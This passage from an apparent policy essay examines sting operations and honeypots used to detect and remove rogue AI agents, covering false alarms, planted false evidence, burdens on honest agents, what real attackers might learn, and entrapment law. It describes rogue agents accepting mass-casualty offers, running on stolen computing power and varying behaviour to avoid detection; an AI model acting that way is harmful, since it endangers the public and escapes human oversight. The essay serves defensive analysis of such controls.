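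The uranium cases show how hard this can be even with people. Moldovan police caught the middleman, but his boss got away. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest comparing records from different decoys, which might show that the same agents, or agents with the same operator, had visited several of them. They warn that AI agents can vary their behaviour more than older attack software, so it is still unclear how reliable such matches would be. Capturing a copy of an agent might help more, because defenders could examine its instructions, accounts and notes.

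### Innocent agents and mistaken reports

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false alarms from one. A case in August 2026 shows how one can still happen. According to SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a diary entry from a centre that monitors internet attacks, somebody found a honeypot imitating an AI service and listed it among "free" AI services. A genuine coding agent then connected to it and sent its session history and details of its files. The agent's user presumably just wanted free computing.

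Attackers can also plant false evidence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks in which attackers fed the web domains of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those companies. A reckless rogue agent could similarly accept a fake offer in a competitor's name. Defenders would therefore need evidence from the machine itself before removing anything, which would slow them down and lower *s*.

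Stings could also burden the agents that behave well. If 90 percent of offers are fake, about nine in ten honest reports about clients will lead the police back to their own stings. Agencies in different countries might investigate each other. A shared, confidential list of current stings would let agencies discard these reports quickly, but agents might still stop reporting if they thought nearly every client was a police officer. But defenders would also learn which agents report terrible offers, and those agents may be worth leaving alone.

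### What real clients could learn

Somebody who wants to kill many people could study fake offers too. If he learned how officers approached agents, what they paid and which questions the agents asked, he could write a more convincing offer. A carelessly written fake offer might also contain a dangerous idea he hadn't thought of.

The last problem is fairly easy to fix, because an offer can make its purpose clear without technical detail. The others involve a trade-off. Stings deter agents only if agents hear about them, but the more defenders reveal about their methods, the more both buyers and sellers learn. Publishing the number of fake offers and the number of sellers removed would help deter agents without revealing those methods. But agents would have to take the figures on trust unless an independent auditor could confirm them.

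Clients would also learn that they are in danger. A person who knows that investigators pose as willing sellers may decide not to ask, which protects the public even if every rogue agent is reckless.

### Entrapment and the law on undercover work

The law on stings was made for human suspects. In American federal courts, a defendant can claim entrapment if the government induced the crime and he wasn't already disposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents wrote to a man under false identities for 26 months before he ordered illegal material by post. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction.

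The entrapment defence discourages police from manufacturing crimes that would never otherwise have happened. Defenders have the same reason to limit the pressure they apply, even though a rogue agent can't stand trial and so can't use the defence. An agent that gives in only after the hundredth offer, at a price no client could pay, may be no danger to anyone, and defenders could have spent the effort of removing it on finding one that accepts the first offer.

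Investigators could judge disposition better in software than in a person. If they recovered a working copy of an agent, they could test it with thousands of ordinary offers and no persuasion, as agents might test one another, which nobody could do with the defendant in *Jacobson*.

An agent caught in an undercover operation may be running on stolen computing power, so shutting it down could damage an innocent owner's business. The machine may also be in a country where the investigators have no authority. A company that poses, without police approval, as a client seeking a mass-casualty attack could break the law or set off a real terrorism investigation. Governments would need to decide in advance who may make such offers and who may shut down a machine as a result.

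If a sting led to the person who launched the agent, a court would also have to decide what he was guilty of. He may have told the agent only to earn money and never seen the offer it accepted.
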